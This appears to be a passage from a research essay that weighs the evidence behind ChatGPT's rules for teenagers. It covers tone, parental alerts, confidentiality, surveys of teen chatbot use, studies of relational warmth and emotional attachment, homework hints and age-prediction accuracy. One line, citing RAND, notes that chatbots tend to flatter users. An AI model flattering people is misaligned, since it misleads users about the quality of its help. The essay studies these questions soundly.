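The exposé still provoked reactance, but directed it at food companies. It changed the lesson's content as well as its tone, so neither healthy-eating experiment shows what would happen if an adult gave the usual advice more respectfully.

Yeager and two colleagues asked people to swallow an unpleasant "medicine", which was really the yeast spread Vegemite. Some heard "you might consider taking the medicine" and others "just take the medicine". The first group consumed 60% more. People with more testosterone, which rises at puberty in both sexes, responded more strongly to the respectful wording. The result supports respectful wording for users of any age, but because all the participants were adults, it only indirectly supports the claim that teenagers need it more.

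There is some evidence from adolescents too. Teachers attached a handwritten note to seventh-graders' essays. Half the notes said only that the comments were feedback, while the others said the teacher had very high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them. Among Black pupils, the note about high expectations raised the share who chose to revise their essay from 17% to 72%, but it had no significant effect on White pupils. The experiment had only 44 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The note would also be hard to copy in a chatbot. A teacher who writes "I know that you can reach them" has read the pupil's work all year, whereas a chatbot that claimed the same faith in a stranger would be using a relational cue, probably a false one.

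Advice also needs the right content to work, even when it is delivered respectfully. In another experiment, high-school pupils attended workshops designed to support autonomy. Some workshops taught coping skills and others taught that people can change. A month later, each pupil was left out of an online ball game and then decided how much hot sauce the player who had excluded them would have to eat. Pupils who had learned coping skills served as much as pupils who had attended no workshop. Those who had learned that people can change served 40% less than the other two groups combined.

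Yeager and colleagues acknowledge that research has not definitively shown that a programme's tone can undermine behaviour change. The evidence therefore moderately supports the part of "treat teens like teens" under which a model shouldn't talk down to them. It doesn't show that a respectful tone will make teenagers safer, or that adults should get a different tone. The other part of the commitment, not treating teenagers as adults, needs separate evidence for each restriction. Yeager and colleagues accept, for example, that licensing young drivers in stages can prevent deaths.

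### Two replies to a teenager who vapes

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that he vapes every day and is tired of hearing about it from his mother. The chatbot could give the same facts and advice in two ways:

- **Commanding:** "You must stop vaping. Nicotine is addictive and can harm a brain that is still developing. Call a quitline today, and no excuses."
- **Autonomy-supportive:** "I'd recommend stopping, because nicotine is addictive and can harm a brain that is still developing. It's your decision. If you want to try, a quitline can help you make a plan that suits you."

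Both replies contain a warning, a recommendation and a source of help. They differ mainly in tone, unlike the iRAISE Lab's two replies about a jealous friend, so researchers could test the effect of tone by giving each reply to different teenagers.

The autonomy-supportive reply still recommends stopping. "It's your decision" is true, since the chatbot can't take the boy's vape away. A model that left out the recommendation to sound respectful would give worse advice and arguably break OpenAI's commitment to put safety first. A useful instruction would be: "State the risk and your recommendation plainly, give the reason, acknowledge that the user will decide, and do not scold."

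The healthy-eating experiments suggest adding something like "The company that sells you refills profits when you can't stop." This resembles the American "truth" campaign against smoking, whose advertisements showed rebellious teenagers confronting tobacco executives. Researchers estimated that the campaign kept 450,000 adolescents from starting to smoke. But it ran on television for years, and the estimate covers only teenagers who hadn't started, while this boy already vapes daily and may be addicted. He might also object that the chatbot's owner profits when he can't stop chatting.

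None of these experiments involved a person in immediate danger, so they are no reason to soften the "Don't" in the reply to the girl with half a bottle of vodka. She has minutes to decide and may not get a second chance, whereas a boy deciding whether to quit vaping will make that decision many times, mostly when nobody is there to tell him what to do.

### How parents find out

Respecting a teenager's choices leaves open the question of when parents should become involved. *Key Developmental Needs of Adolescence*, from the UCLA Center for the Developing Adolescent, lists seven needs, including both respect and support from parents or other caring adults.

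For years, researchers measured how closely parents monitored their children by asking how much the parents knew about their children's friends and whereabouts. *A Historical Overview of the Field* points out that these questions measure what parents know, not what they do to find out. Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr separated the two in 2000, in a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. They compared three ways parents might learn things: the child tells them unprompted, the parents ask, or the parents set rules that require the child to report. How much parents knew was most closely related to how much the child chose to tell them.

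Teenagers with nothing to hide have less reason to keep quiet, so this finding does not prove that telling parents keeps teenagers out of trouble. Kiesner (2009) wrote that researchers had not yet adequately tested this by following the same families over time. Still, the finding casts doubt on the assumption that parents can learn most of what they need to know through questions and rules.

Stattin and Kerr's result also bears on OpenAI's rule against helping teenagers hide unsafe behaviour. Refusing to tell a 14-year-old how to mask the smell of alcohol doesn't make her more willing to talk to her parents, and if she finds the refusal threatening, she may stop mentioning alcohol to the chatbot too. The result better supports instructing the model to offer to help her tell someone, by working out a first sentence or choosing which adult to approach. It doesn't justify treating all privacy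 as concealment, since a teenager who expects some privacy may be more willing to volunteer the rest.

### Contraception and confidentiality

Teenagers may avoid or delay health care if they expect a clinic to tell their parents. For *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (2002), Reddy and colleagues surveyed girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin in 1999, and 950 replied, 85% of those approached. If the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted prescribed contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Among 17-year-olds the figure was 56%.

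Eleven percent would delay or give up tests or treatment for infections, although the survey made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives. Similarly, if a chatbot company notifies parents about a few dangerous topics, some teenagers may assume that it reports others too.

These were stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than observed behaviour. A girl filling in a clinic form can object to a rule by saying she would leave, without committing herself to leaving, and she might stay if the rule took effect and she needed the pill. The survey also left out girls who were already avoiding clinics for fear of being found out. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on a national survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics, in which about 60% said their parents already knew they were there. Most said that if a law required clinics to notify parents, they would keep using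 the clinic or switch to methods that need no prescription, such as condoms.

Two studies of actual changes in the law found different effects. One Illinois county began requiring parental consent for contraceptives in 1998. Zavodny (2004), in *Fertility and parental consent for minors to receive contraceptives*, found that the share of births to women under 19 then rose compared with nearby counties. This fits Reddy and colleagues' survey, although something else could have changed in a single county at the same time. *Parental involvement laws and fertility behavior* (2003) examined state laws that required parents' involvement in a minor's abortion. After those laws took effect, fewer minors became pregnant, apparently because they used more contraception, and so they had fewer abortions.

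Both results make sense if teenagers try to avoid whatever would bring in their parents. A law that involves parents in abortion gives a girl an extra reason to use contraception, while a law that involves them in contraception discourages her from getting it. On this reading, a chatbot that alerted parents when a girl asked about the pill would be like the Illinois rule. The evidence counts against such alerts, and against treating a private question about contraception as a request to conceal something unsafe.

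### Alerts when life is at risk

The case for telling parents is much stronger when a teenager may be suicidal, because a parent who doesn't know can't book an appointment or lock away medicines. Researchers in Philadelphia asked more than 5,000 adolescents aged 11 to 17, and a parent of each, whether the adolescent had ever thought about suicide. When adolescents said they had, about half of their parents didn't know, according to PolicyLab, a research centre at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. PolicyLab also says that most teenagers with suicidal thoughts receive no treatment and that parents are the "gatekeepers" to it.

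The hospital reports in *Parents and Teens Don't See Eye to Eye on Suicide Risk* that adolescents also denied between 48% and 67.5% of the thoughts about suicide or death that their parents reported. A chatbot that relies on what a teenager types would miss some of these cases, so the absence of an alert should not reassure parents.

Alerts to parents will lead some teenagers to say less. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had harmed themselves or thought about suicide. Their most common reason for hiding this from doctors and therapists was fear that a parent would find out. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* describes another survey, of 513 young people who had been in therapy,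 in which 39% had never told their clinician about suicidal thoughts. Doubts about confidentiality were again the most common reason.

Teenagers who avoid health care because they worry about confidentiality may be the ones who most need it. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of American pupils who had gone without health care they thought they needed. Boys who gave confidentiality as a reason had more depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts than boys who did not. The pupils reported what they had done rather than predicting what they would do, which makes the evidence stronger, but the boys' distress may have caused their worry about confidentiality.

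*Truth and consequences* (2003), by Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, measured what teenagers actually disclosed when a consent form warned them that researchers might have to tell parents or professionals if they reported being suicidal. According to Fox and colleagues, teenagers who received the warning were 7% less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts. That is far below the 59% in the Wisconsin survey, though the two studies concern different secrets.

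The benefit of alerts depends heavily on how many teenagers they deter from confiding in the chatbot. Suppose 100 teenagers would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if it kept them private, and half their parents don't know. If alerts deter 7 of them and the software detects all the rest, about 46 parents who didn't know find out. If alerts deter 59, only about 20 do, and those 59 teenagers also miss any crisis advice the chatbot would have given. Telling even 46 parents helps only if they respond well, and the Philadelphia study measured what parents knew but not what they would do after a notification.

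How parents are told may matter as much as whether they are told. Fox and colleagues found that teenagers whose therapists had told a parent without involving them thought they were less likely to disclose again and had worse relationships with their parents. Therapists may have acted alone more often when those relationships were already bad. The pattern also may not hold for boys, because 95% of the participants who gave their sex at birth were female. The finding still supports an alert that the teenager knows about and can help to word, unless waiting would be dangerous or the parent is the source of the harm.

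OpenAI's commitment to be open with teenagers about what to expect supports the same conclusion, but it has a drawback, because a clear warning about alerts is much like the consent form that reduced disclosure. A company that hid the alerts might learn of more suicidal teenagers at first, until the teenagers discovered that it had secretly told their parents.

When a teenager's life is in imminent danger, the evidence supports notifying parents despite that drawback, because a parent may be the only person able to reach the teenager in time. The argument for OpenAI's notifications about eating disorders is weaker if the danger is building over months, because the chatbot has time to help a girl tell her parents herself, and a girl who expects it to report her can stop mentioning food.

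## Surveys and experiments on teenagers using chatbots

Rules about tone, crisis advice and alerts to parents matter most for teenagers who bring personal problems to a chatbot. Estimates of the share of teenagers who do this range from 3% to 32% in recent surveys, partly because researchers asked different questions of different age groups.

### How many teenagers confide in a chatbot

Most teenagers use chatbots for more ordinary reasons. For the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 12% had got emotional support from one.

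Several other surveys give higher figures. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) asked people aged 12 to 21 about mental health advice. The University of Ottawa reports on a large study of school pupils in Ontario, and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers American children aged 9 to 17. The lowest figure comes from an English survey, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), which questioned more young people than the three American surveys combined.

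| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England | Using general-purpose AI for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Getting emotional support from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Using a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
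| uOttawa | 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario | Asking a chatbot for help with feelings or advice about relationships | 21% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 | Using AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 32% (37% of those who use AI) |

If a girl asks ChatGPT why her best friend has gone quiet, the Ontario survey would count her because she asked for advice about a relationship, but she could truthfully answer no in the English survey if she doesn't think of it as mental health support. McBain and colleagues' survey also included young adults. The odds of having used a chatbot in this way were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, so their 19% probably overstates the figure for the age group that company rules cover.

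A change in wording also complicates the trend. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) compares the 19.2% with 13.1% in an earlier RAND survey. The earlier survey, described in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", and the later one added "stressed". A student who used a chatbot only when stressed about exams might have answered no the first time and yes the second. Use has probably grown, but some of the rise may come from the added word.

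The surveys consistently found that chatbots often supplement other help instead of replacing it. Of the English students who used AI for their mental health, 92% had also used another form of support, although 63% wanted more. Young Americans who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot. OpenAI's instruction to encourage offline help may therefore be redundant for many of these users, who already have such help and find it insufficient.

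Surveys of "AI companions" need even more care. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, cite a Common Sense Media survey in which roughly three quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used one. This figure can include teenagers who don't have an artificial boyfriend or best friend. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" but also counted ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Robb, who co-wrote the survey's report, quotes instructions to respondents that excluded homework helpers but gave chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind" as an example of companion use, so a boy who once told ChatGPT about a football match could reasonably say yes.

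All these figures depend on what young people remember and are willing to admit. McClain and colleagues recruited teenagers through their parents, as did the firm that ran Common Sense Media's 2026 survey (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). A teenager who answers on the family computer may leave out conversations she has hidden from her parents. Of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice, 63% told RAND's researchers that nobody knew about it.

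Users also can't easily judge whether the advice was good. In the American survey, 92% rated it somewhat or very helpful, but RAND cautions that the ratings may be high because chatbots tend to flatter. In England, only 56% of users called the support helpful.

Unlike tick-box surveys, teenagers' own accounts can show how a problem develops. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) groups teen-relevant accounts of companion chatbots into 53 topics, ranging from emotional support to harm. Some accounts describe comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations, while others describe attachment that displaced friends or schoolwork. Such accounts help identify possible problems but can't show how common they are.

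### Loneliness and the argument over small correlations

Young people who seek comfort from chatbots tend to be worse off than those who don't. In Ontario, they were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. Neugnot-Cerioli reports a finding by Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, that half of vulnerable children said talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all children aged 9 to 17. Vulnerable children were those with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

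In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Even so, frequency of use is a poor guide to whether a particular child is lonely. Treating the survey's four levels of use as equal steps gives a correlation of about 0.15, so use accounts for only about 2% of the variation in loneliness. The survey's definition of "AI" also included search summaries and writing assistants, so some daily users may never have confided in a chatbot.

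Psychologists studying social media have argued for years over correlations of this size. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in many defensible ways, depending on which questions they count as measures of wellbeing and which background differences they adjust for. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran thousands of versions of the analysis and looked at the whole range of results. They found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, and judged the effects "too small to warrant policy change".

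Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) used the same method in *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health*, but analyzed social media separately from television and other technology, and girls separately from boys. For girls, the typical correlation between social media use and poor mental health was between 0.11 and 0.24. Haidt has since campaigned to keep children off social media until they are 16.

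Supporters and opponents of restricting teenagers' chatbot use can both cite the same small correlation. If 20% of teenagers are depressed and half of all teenagers are heavy users, a correlation of 0.06 between heavy use and depression means that about 22% of heavy users and 18% of light users are depressed. If heavy use causes that difference, it adds about 48,000 cases of depression for every million heavy users. With a correlation of 0.20, the rates are 28% and 12%. A supporter can then correctly say that depression is more than twice as common among heavy users, and an opponent can correctly say that use explains 4% of the variation in depression and that 72% of heavy users are not depressed. The choice of policy depends on what causes the correlation, what a restriction would take away from heavy users who are not depressed, and how much each matters.

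The direction of cause is just as uncertain for chatbots. Common Sense Media says lonely children may be seeking support from AI, or relying on AI may be displacing healthier ways of coping. If loneliness comes first, limiting chatbot use could remove a comfort without making anyone less lonely.

Following the same people over time helps to separate the two. Kim and colleagues cite research on young adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later use of technology for company or escape, which was linked to dependence on AI. That suggests distress often comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, and its results depended on the measure. When a single question measured isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection,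 feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict disconnection.

### Which chatbot young adolescents prefer

Experiments avoid the problem of telling cause from effect, because researchers decide who gets which chatbot. Pilyoung Kim, who also took part in the iRAISE Lab, and her colleagues tested the relational cues that OpenAI now restricts. They recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, and showed them two written conversations in which a chatbot comforts a pupil whose group has ignored their project ideas.

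In one conversation, the chatbot has a relational style. It says it cares and is proud of the pupil, and adds, "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it has what the researchers call a transparent style. It says AI doesn't experience feelings, and talks about what many students go through. Both versions encourage the pupil to speak to the group, and they are almost the same length. Everyone read both, in random order.

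Of the children who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Including the 31 children who wanted neither or weren't sure lowers the share who preferred the relational chatbot to about 60%. Parents were more cautious, but 53% of those with a view also chose the relational chatbot for their child.

The children's ratings differed most on emotional closeness, which averaged 3.6 out of 5 for the relational chatbot and 2.8 for the transparent one. The children also rated the relational chatbot as more human-like, likeable and trustworthy.

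The children in Kim and colleagues' study probably found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful than the relational one, though still useful. Their average helpfulness ratings were 3.88 for the transparent style and 4.29 for the relational style. That gap is wider than the one for trust, which the researchers treat as real. Yet they conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, which would mean a company could remove relational cues with little downside. Their statistical model, which adjusted for background characteristics, put the difference in helpfulness just short of significance (*p* = 0.082). A simple comparison of each child's two ratings would have made it clearly significant.

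Children who preferred the relational style had, on average, poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. On an anxiety scale where young people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the relational group averaged 51.3 and the transparent group 44.9. If one child were picked at random from each group, the child who preferred the relational style would be the more anxious about two times in three. Depression did not differ significantly between the groups.

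The children who preferred the warm, relational chatbot scored 51.3, which is close to average, so this score is weak evidence that such chatbots attract troubled children. The 35 or so children who preferred the transparent chatbot were the unusual group, because they were calmer than most. Family relationships give more support to the idea of vulnerability, since the children who preferred the relational chatbot scored about a third of a standard deviation below average on them.

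A child's preference for a chatbot also doesn't show that the chatbot harms them. The children read for a few minutes about someone else's conversation instead of chatting themselves, and nobody checked whether they later relied on AI or saw less of their friends. An anxious child might prefer a warm chatbot because it would do them good. Kim and colleagues say that their data don't directly show emotional reliance.

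The experiment supports the claim that relational cues make a chatbot feel closer, especially to children who may want closeness. It can't show which cue is responsible, because the relational chatbot combines sympathy, praise and promises. The transparent chatbot is also rather stiff, because it refers to itself as "AI" and cites research to an upset child. A third version could say "That sounds horrible, and it makes sense that you're upset" without claiming to care. If children found that version as helpful as the relational one, they would lose little from OpenAI's ban on implied feelings.

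### What month-long experiments with adults add

To find out how a chatbot's warmth affects people over time, researchers have to let them talk to it for weeks. The main experiments of this kind have involved adults.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

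None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use. As with a survey, this result can't show what caused what, and lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they could compare types of chatbot but could not measure the effect of having one at all. Their participants were about 40 years old on average.

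Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied warmth more directly. In the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text, they found a pattern that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and they added or subtracted it to increase or reduce that behaviour. The warmest version of the model joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and participants talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

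The warm chatbots were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but this lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People did not find them more helpful. Even so, people with warm chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended and wished more strongly for AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed that pattern.

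Warmth made no discernible difference to emotional health, and the result was precise enough to make an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. It also had no clear effect on loneliness or social connection. So in adults, over a month, relational cues increased attachment without measurably changing the average person's wellbeing.

Serious harm to a few people might not show up even in an average that precise. If one person in 100 got worse by half a standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.005 standard deviations. The suicides that led to lawsuits against AI companies are far rarer than one in 100, and an experiment on the general population cannot show whether a chatbot contributed to them.

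For people who write rules, Kirk and colleagues' most useful finding is that attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and fell at the warmest, which people seem to have found excessive. A company that toned down an extravagantly affectionate chatbot could therefore make users more attached to it. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already closer to the moderate setting than to the warmest. A rule against extreme displays of affection would still allow the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment, while OpenAI's broader wording about implied feelings could cover it.

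The experiment by Kirk and colleagues also tested the effect of chatbot memory, which California's SB 1119 would limit for young users. Participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations saw it as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100, but memory mostly had no effect. This weakens the case that memory is a main cause of attachment, at least for adults.

Other researchers have compared chatbots with alternatives. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 first-semester university students, the participants closest in age to teenagers. For two weeks they texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the diary. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov,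 2026) describes an experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, who may have enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier.

These results moderately support OpenAI's commitment to encourage human relationships. However, the University of British Columbia's researchers paired each student with someone to text, whereas a chatbot's advice to talk to a friend does not provide one for a 14-year-old who has none.

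It isn't clear whether teenagers would respond more strongly than adults. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, argues in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) that teenagers learn how relationships work from emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family. An adult who spends a month with a warm chatbot has already had years of those moments, while a 13-year-old may be missing them. This is a reason to expect more harm at younger ages, but the harm would be a loss of social skill over years, which a four-week experiment can't measure. Teenagers might also respond less strongly than adults, because they may tire of chatbots faster or see more of their friends in a day at school than many adults do in a month. Audits in which researchers pose as teenagers don't settle the question, because they record the chatbot's replies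 and not a teenager's reaction.

The rule against encouraging emotional dependence is currently based on one study of what young adolescents prefer and several studies of how adults behave. This evidence is enough to justify banning claims such as "I'll always love you", since a chatbot can give good advice without them, but it is too weak to justify banning ordinary sympathy, which children in Kim and colleagues' study may have found helpful.

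### Homework answers and hints

Many more teenagers use AI for schoolwork than confide in it. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of American teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, and nearly two thirds of those used it in ways that the organisation classed as offloading critical thinking. These figures don't show how much they learned. Researchers have tested a chatbot's effect on learning more directly in a trial with school pupils.

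Among children who have trouble staying focused on assignments, 56% use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children, according to Common Sense Media. Users might therefore do worse in exams than non-users even if AI helped them, so comparing the two groups' marks wouldn't show whether it does.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Much of the argument for features such as ChatGPT's Study Mode is based on this experiment. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, pupils practised mathematics problems with their notes and textbooks, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that the researchers had told to give hints instead of answers. Pupils then sat an exam with no help.

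During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the book group. Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot had simply asked for the answer, and they didn't realise they had learned less.

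This is good evidence that easy answers can undermine practice. It is better than any evidence available for the rules on romance or dependence, because the researchers measured the outcome that the rule is supposed to improve. The tutor's hints prevented a loss, but pupils who had used them did not do significantly better in the exam than pupils who had used no AI.

The researchers also gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot got the problems wrong about half the time. Some of the damage may therefore have come from wrong answers rather than from pupils getting answers without effort. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so an ordinary chatbot might do less damage today, or more if pupils trust it enough to stop working through problems themselves.

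A rule that always withholds answers from teenagers would go further than this evidence supports. Bastani and colleagues studied pupils practising a skill they would soon have to use alone. A 16-year-old who wants to check her finished equations, or who needs one conversion for a chemistry report, is doing something different. A narrower instruction would be: "If the user is practising, ask for an attempt, give a hint, and explain the full solution after a real try. If the user is checking finished work or needs the result for another task, give it."

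Under that instruction, pupils can lie about having finished, and some will. But Bastani and colleagues ran their practice sessions in a classroom, where pupils could use only the help they were given. At home, a pupil who keeps getting hints can paste the question into another chatbot and copy the answer.

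## Age as a stand-in for maturity, and software that guesses age

OpenAI's rules for teenagers apply only when ChatGPT treats an account as a teenager's. The software can get a user's age wrong, so a 14-year-old who registered as 19 might get an adult's replies. Even when it gets the age right, the rules may not suit the user's maturity. For example, ChatGPT might refuse to act out a scene from a school play with a level-headed 17-year-old. Better software would help only with the first problem.

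### How far teenagers and adults overlap

Suppose 16-year-olds score half a standard deviation below adults on average on some trait, such as resistance to pressure (*d* = 0.5), and both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. About 31% of the 16-year-olds would score above the adult average. If you paired 16-year-olds and adults at random, the 16-year-old would score higher in about 36% of pairs. Defoe and colleagues found a smaller gap in risk-taking, so the overlap there would be greater.

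Protective rules are mostly meant for people who are well below average in maturity. If a rule helps only people who score more than one standard deviation below the adult average, it would help 31% of the 16-year-olds and 16% of the adults. An age cutoff would restrict the other 69% of 16-year-olds for no benefit and leave out the 16% of adults the rule would help. Most services have far more adults than teenagers. On a service with 9 million adults and 1 million minors who all resembled these 16-year-olds, the rule would help about 1.4 million adults and 310,000 minors. A cutoff would fit younger users better. If 13-year-olds averaged one standard deviation below adults, the rule would help half of them.

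People of the same age can also differ in ways that matter for particular rules. Doctors consider it normal for boys to start puberty at any age from about 9 to 14, so one 13-year-old may be four years into puberty while his classmate hasn't begun. If puberty makes rewards more attractive, as the dual systems model holds, the first boy feels a stronger pull towards a dangerous stunt. A 19-year-old with an intellectual disability may still need the simpler explanations designed for younger users. A calorie target is more dangerous for a 30-year-old recovering from anorexia than for most 15-year-olds.

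How well age indicates maturity also depends on culture and topic. Age was a poorer guide in some of the countries Icenogle and colleagues studied than in others, and families differ in how much independence they expect at 16. Because of the maturity gap, a 16-year-old may be ready for a full answer about contraception but not for tips on carrying out a dare.

Age limits still have good reasons behind them. Teenagers and parents can predict which rules will apply, and a regulator can check whether a company applied them. Asking for a date of birth is easy and reveals only one fact, whereas judging maturity would require something like a psychological assessment of every user. An age limit also treats everyone of the same age equally, while software that judged maturity from people's writing would probably favour teenagers from good schools and those writing in their first language.

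The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) defines a child as anyone under 18, unless a country's law sets an earlier age of majority, but it also recognizes that children mature gradually. Under Article 5, parents should guide children "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child", which means that adults should direct children less as they become more able to exercise their rights themselves. Article 12 gives children's views weight according to their age and maturity. The Convention binds governments, not companies, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. It also gives no guidance on what a chatbot should tell a 15-year-old. Still, rules that treat everyone from 13 to 17 identically are hard to reconcile with it.

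ChatGPT seems to treat younger and older teenagers roughly alike. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 risk assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, compared accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds. Testers detected no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, objects that treating a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike stops teenagers from gradually developing autonomy.

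### How ChatGPT estimates age

Since January 2026 OpenAI has used both the age people give at sign-up and age prediction, which is software that estimates from how an account is used whether its user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about.

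An age prediction can change, so an account that has been treated as an adult's for months may move into ChatGPT for Teens. The user then gets an email and an invitation to verify their age. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the teenage version.

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images, and stops running age prediction on accounts that have been through the check.

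None of these signals is unique to teenagers. A mother may ask about eighth-grade algebra every weekday at four, and a night-shift nurse may be online at the same hours as a teenager on summer holiday. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to identify minors from conversation alone, using 8,328 Chinese dialogues written largely by language models (*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, 2026). They warn against labelling an adult a minor because a conversation contains school, family or emotional vocabulary. Their software therefore has to distinguish between clues that describe the user now, the user's child or a memory of school.

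Zhang and colleagues' software puts a speaker in the adult group when a conversation contains too little evidence of age, although they stress that this doesn't verify adulthood. OpenAI's default is the opposite. Two companies with equally good software could therefore treat the same user differently if that user reveals little.

### What 90% accuracy means for 10 million accounts

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1 million of them belonging to minors, and its software classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. The software flags 900,000 minors and misses 100,000. It also wrongly flags 900,000 of the 9 million adults, so half of the accounts placed in the teenage version belong to adults.

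The company can change these numbers without improving the software. Age prediction typically produces a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats someone as a minor. Lowering that threshold correctly identifies more minors but also misclassifies more adults. The table shows the trade-off if scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged |
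|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | about 380,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 95% | 50,000 | about 1.6 million |
| 99% | 10,000 | about 3.7 million |

As the share of minors caught rises, each extra minor caught means placing more adults in the teenage version. Raising the share from 80% to 90% misplaces about five more adults per extra minor caught, and raising it from 95% to 99% misplaces about 50. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) similarly concludes that no current method of checking age can keep all minors out without also blocking large numbers of adults. OpenAI's default for uncertain cases moves its system towards the bottom of the table.

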